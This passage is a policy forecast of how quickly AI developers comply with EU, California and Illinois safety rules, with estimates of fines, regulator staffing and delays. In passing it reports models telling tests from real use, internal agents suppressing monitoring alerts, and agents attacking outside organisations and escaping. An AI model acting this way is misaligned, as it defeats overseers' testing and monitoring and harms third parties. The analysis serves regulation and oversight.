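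The EU can also impose large fines. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request for information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If skipping a safety test were worth €30 million to that developer, then under the deterrence model it should run the test if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above 5%. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua. If a court counted one violation per entity for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, so the demand that OpenAI give up its profits is probably the larger threat.

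The Commission has acted early before under a similar law. The Digital Services Act began to bind the largest online platforms in August 2023, and Christoph writes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission may move as quickly on AI. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open as early as December 2026, four months after the enforcement powers began.

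### What should slow it down

The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI safety team had 38 of the office's 145 staff, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that it had over 40, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

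Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six is less than a quarter of that, but supervision includes more than evaluation. Adding the 34 people in the regulation and compliance team to the official's 38 gives 72, or 45% of the target, though some of the 34 presumably work on other parts of the act. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

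Funding posts doesn't guarantee that the office can fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the British government's initial funding for its own AI institute, and found at least two people who had left Brussels for the British institute within a year. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help with evaluations, but its members are not full-time inspectors.

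Much of the relevant conduct is hard to see, and more staff would not change that. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena points out that developers decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. An inspector could therefore read every test report and still not know which tests the company chose to leave out.

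The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but an AI developer may not intend its model to do this and may be misled along with the regulator. According to the California complaint that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

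It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the conduct that has caused the most alarm. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The AI Office still asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that account from Euronews, adds that legal experts dispute whether the act applies. The scope of California's SB 53 is also unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, still discusses which companies it should cover, more than a year after its enactment.

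Competition gives governments, as well as firms, a reason to hesitate. Uuk reports that the Commission has yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, because doing so could harm Europe if other countries don't follow. Fear of losing competitiveness has already slowed the AI Act, and the EU delayed its rules on some high-risk uses by 16 months. That delay may make developers doubt the next deadline.

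### The estimates

The estimates below are the author's own, based on judgement as well as the older cases. Each gives the number of months from enactment until half of the covered developers change their conduct, or until half of the relevant incidents or models show the sign in the last column. Each range in brackets should contain the true figure 80% of the time.

In this forecast, a "general duty" requires developers to take reasonable measures. It starts to apply after a year, and the regulator takes no formal action against a named developer in the first three years. A "specific duty" sets out exactly what must be done and which developers must do it. It has a named deadline within a year of enactment, or 18 months for audits, and the regulator takes its first formal action within six months of that deadline.

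| Duty | General duty, no early enforcement | Specific duty, early action | Observable sign of a change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing documents | 30 (12 to 84) | 12 (4 to 30) | the developer reports tests for dangerous capabilities that it did not run before |
| Reporting incidents | 60 (18 to over 180) | 18 (9 to 42) | when an incident comes to light in another way, the regulator already has a report |
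| Outside audits | 84 (36 to over 180) | 36 (30 to 70) | a later audit confirms that the developer fixed what an earlier one found |
| Security of model weights | 72 (30 to over 180) | 36 (16 to 72) | the developer withstands a mock break-in by testers the regulator chose |
| Limits on internal testing | 72 (20 to over 180) | 15 (6 to 42) | inspectors who arrive unannounced find the required isolation in place |
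| Delaying or withdrawing a model | 96 (30 to over 180) | 12 (3 to 30) | a model that fails a required test stays off the market until the developer fixes it |

The estimate for outside audits under a specific duty shows how the numbers work. Let A be the months from enactment to the first audit, and B the months from the first audit to the change in the older case. Multiply B by f for the features that speed AI developers up, and by s for those that slow them down:

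months = A + B × f × s.

Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026 and the first audits are due in 2028, so A is about 18 months. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, B was 36 months. The forecast uses 0.4 for f because there are few developers and they already have safety teams, and 1.25 for s because too few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. The result is 18 + 36 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 36 months.

The result depends heavily on f, and no data exist to set its value. With f at 0.7, the result would be about 50 months. The quick end of the range is 30 months, which assumes that developers fix the problems in time for a second audit a year after the first. The slow end is 70 months (18 + 16 + 36), which assumes that legislators postpone the audits by 16 months, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, and that developers then take as long as companies did under Sarbanes-Oxley. If Illinois acts early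 against a developer that ignores its auditor, the forecast for its law is July 2029, with a range from January 2029 to May 2032.

The other estimates follow the same method more loosely. The estimate of 36 months for security is based on the five years carmakers took to introduce the catalytic converter, but is shorter because more of the technology already exists. Under a general duty, the estimate of 96 months for withdrawing a model is close to Meta's delay. The estimate of 84 months for audits is much shorter than the delay in Gujarat because an AI accident in the meantime would probably push a regulator to act. Most of the ranges for general duties have no upper limit because some developers might never comply.

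A specific duty with early action shortens the delay least for publishing documents, which developers tend to do anyway. It shortens the delay most for withdrawing a model, from an estimated eight years to one. A developer loses sales by withdrawing a model, so it has a strong reason to keep arguing when the law is vague.

Real laws fall between these conditions. The AI Act states its duties broadly, but the code of practice adds detail, and the AI Office sent its first requests within weeks of getting its powers. If we count from the act's adoption in June 2024, the estimate for a specific duty would have put the change in incident reporting in December 2025, and the estimate for a general duty puts it in June 2029. The change seems most likely to come in 2027 or 2028, if the duty turns out to cover unreleased models.

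### Delay in model generations

A three-year delay matters more when the product changes several times a year, because a developer trains and sells more generations of models before its conduct changes. The number of generations is the delay divided by the interval between major releases.

OpenAI's 2026 releases give a rough estimate of the time between its major releases. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex by 10 February, when Nolan reported on it. By 21 July, when OpenAI admitted to the hack, its flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. Those dates are 161 days (5.3 months) apart. If OpenAI made only one major release in that time, the interval is at most 5.3 months. If each step in the version number was a major release, there were three, and the interval is about 1.8 months.

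For outside audits under a specific duty, the delay is then

36 / 5.3 ≈ 7 generations, or 36 / 1.8 = 20.

The 84 months under a general duty cover about 16 generations at the slower pace and 47 at the faster one. Even the 12 months for withdrawing a model under a specific duty cover two to seven. The count is crude because GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model and some new versions are only small improvements. It also holds only if developers keep up the pace of early 2026.

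Lawmakers can reduce the damage from delay by attaching duties to every release rather than to particular models or techniques. Most of the models on sale when a law passes will be obsolete before slow developers comply with it, but a habit of testing new models carries over to later ones. Frequent releases also give a regulator more chances to catch a developer that isn't complying.

The regulator has to keep up with new models, though. Suppose that evaluating a model takes six people three months. The AI Office's 36 evaluators could then handle 24 models a year if they did nothing else. If the 12 companies with safety frameworks each released a major model every 5.3 months, there would be about 27 a year, slightly too many for the evaluators. At one every 1.8 months, there would be 80, and most would go unevaluated. A similar backlog forced the EU to postpone its medical device rules repeatedly.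 The AI Office doesn't have to approve models before sale, so its backlog would lead to unchecked releases instead of shortages.

### The case for faster change

These estimates may be too long because they include delays that AI developers don't face. The SEC took over 12 years to write the clawback rule, whereas SB 53 bound developers within about three months. Utilities had to install equipment at each plant, but an AI company can change the settings of its test environment everywhere at once. Anthropic took two models off the market in response to an order, and OpenAI cut off frontier training's live internet access after a pause of less than two weeks. These changes were quicker than the records of trial sponsors and power companies would have led us to expect.

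The AI Act also provides a way to avoid long court cases. Once the AI Office starts talks with a developer about a serious risk, the developer can offer to change its practices, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases. A developer that wants to avoid a fine of 3% of turnover might agree within months to outside testing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they have changed their security and risk assessment since the incidents, and it could turn those changes into commitments.

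This is a strong argument about conduct that outsiders can see. But both quick changes followed either an order about named products or an embarrassing escape, so neither shows that a developer would spend heavily on security or hold back a promising experiment because of a duty that applies to everyone when nobody is checking compliance.

### The case for slower change

The opposite argument is that even the pessimistic estimates assume regulators can find out more than they can. Most of the older cases in which firms changed quickly involved something an outsider could measure, such as lead in a toy or sulfur dioxide in a chimney. Regulators have no comparable way to check a developer's internal tests. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare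 about themselves. If the AI Office can't check those declarations, a developer can satisfy it for years by improving only its paperwork.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI developers' offices. If adopted, this would come closer to the direct monitoring that a meter in a chimney provides, but the teams would still need to know which decisions to look for.

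The dispute over unreleased models could cause an even longer delay. If a court decided that the AI Act doesn't cover them, legislators would have to amend it, and the compliance gap for internal testing would restart from the date of the amendment. The AI Act took over three years to go from the Commission's proposal to adoption. If an amendment took another three years, that would add about seven model generations, at 5.3 months per release, before the new duty became law.

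If the estimates are wrong, developers will probably withdraw models sooner than the table suggests, but take longer to secure their weights and limit their own tests. Regulators can check from outside whether a model is on sale, and they have already seen a developer remove one on the day it had to. They have no such evidence about what happens inside a test environment.
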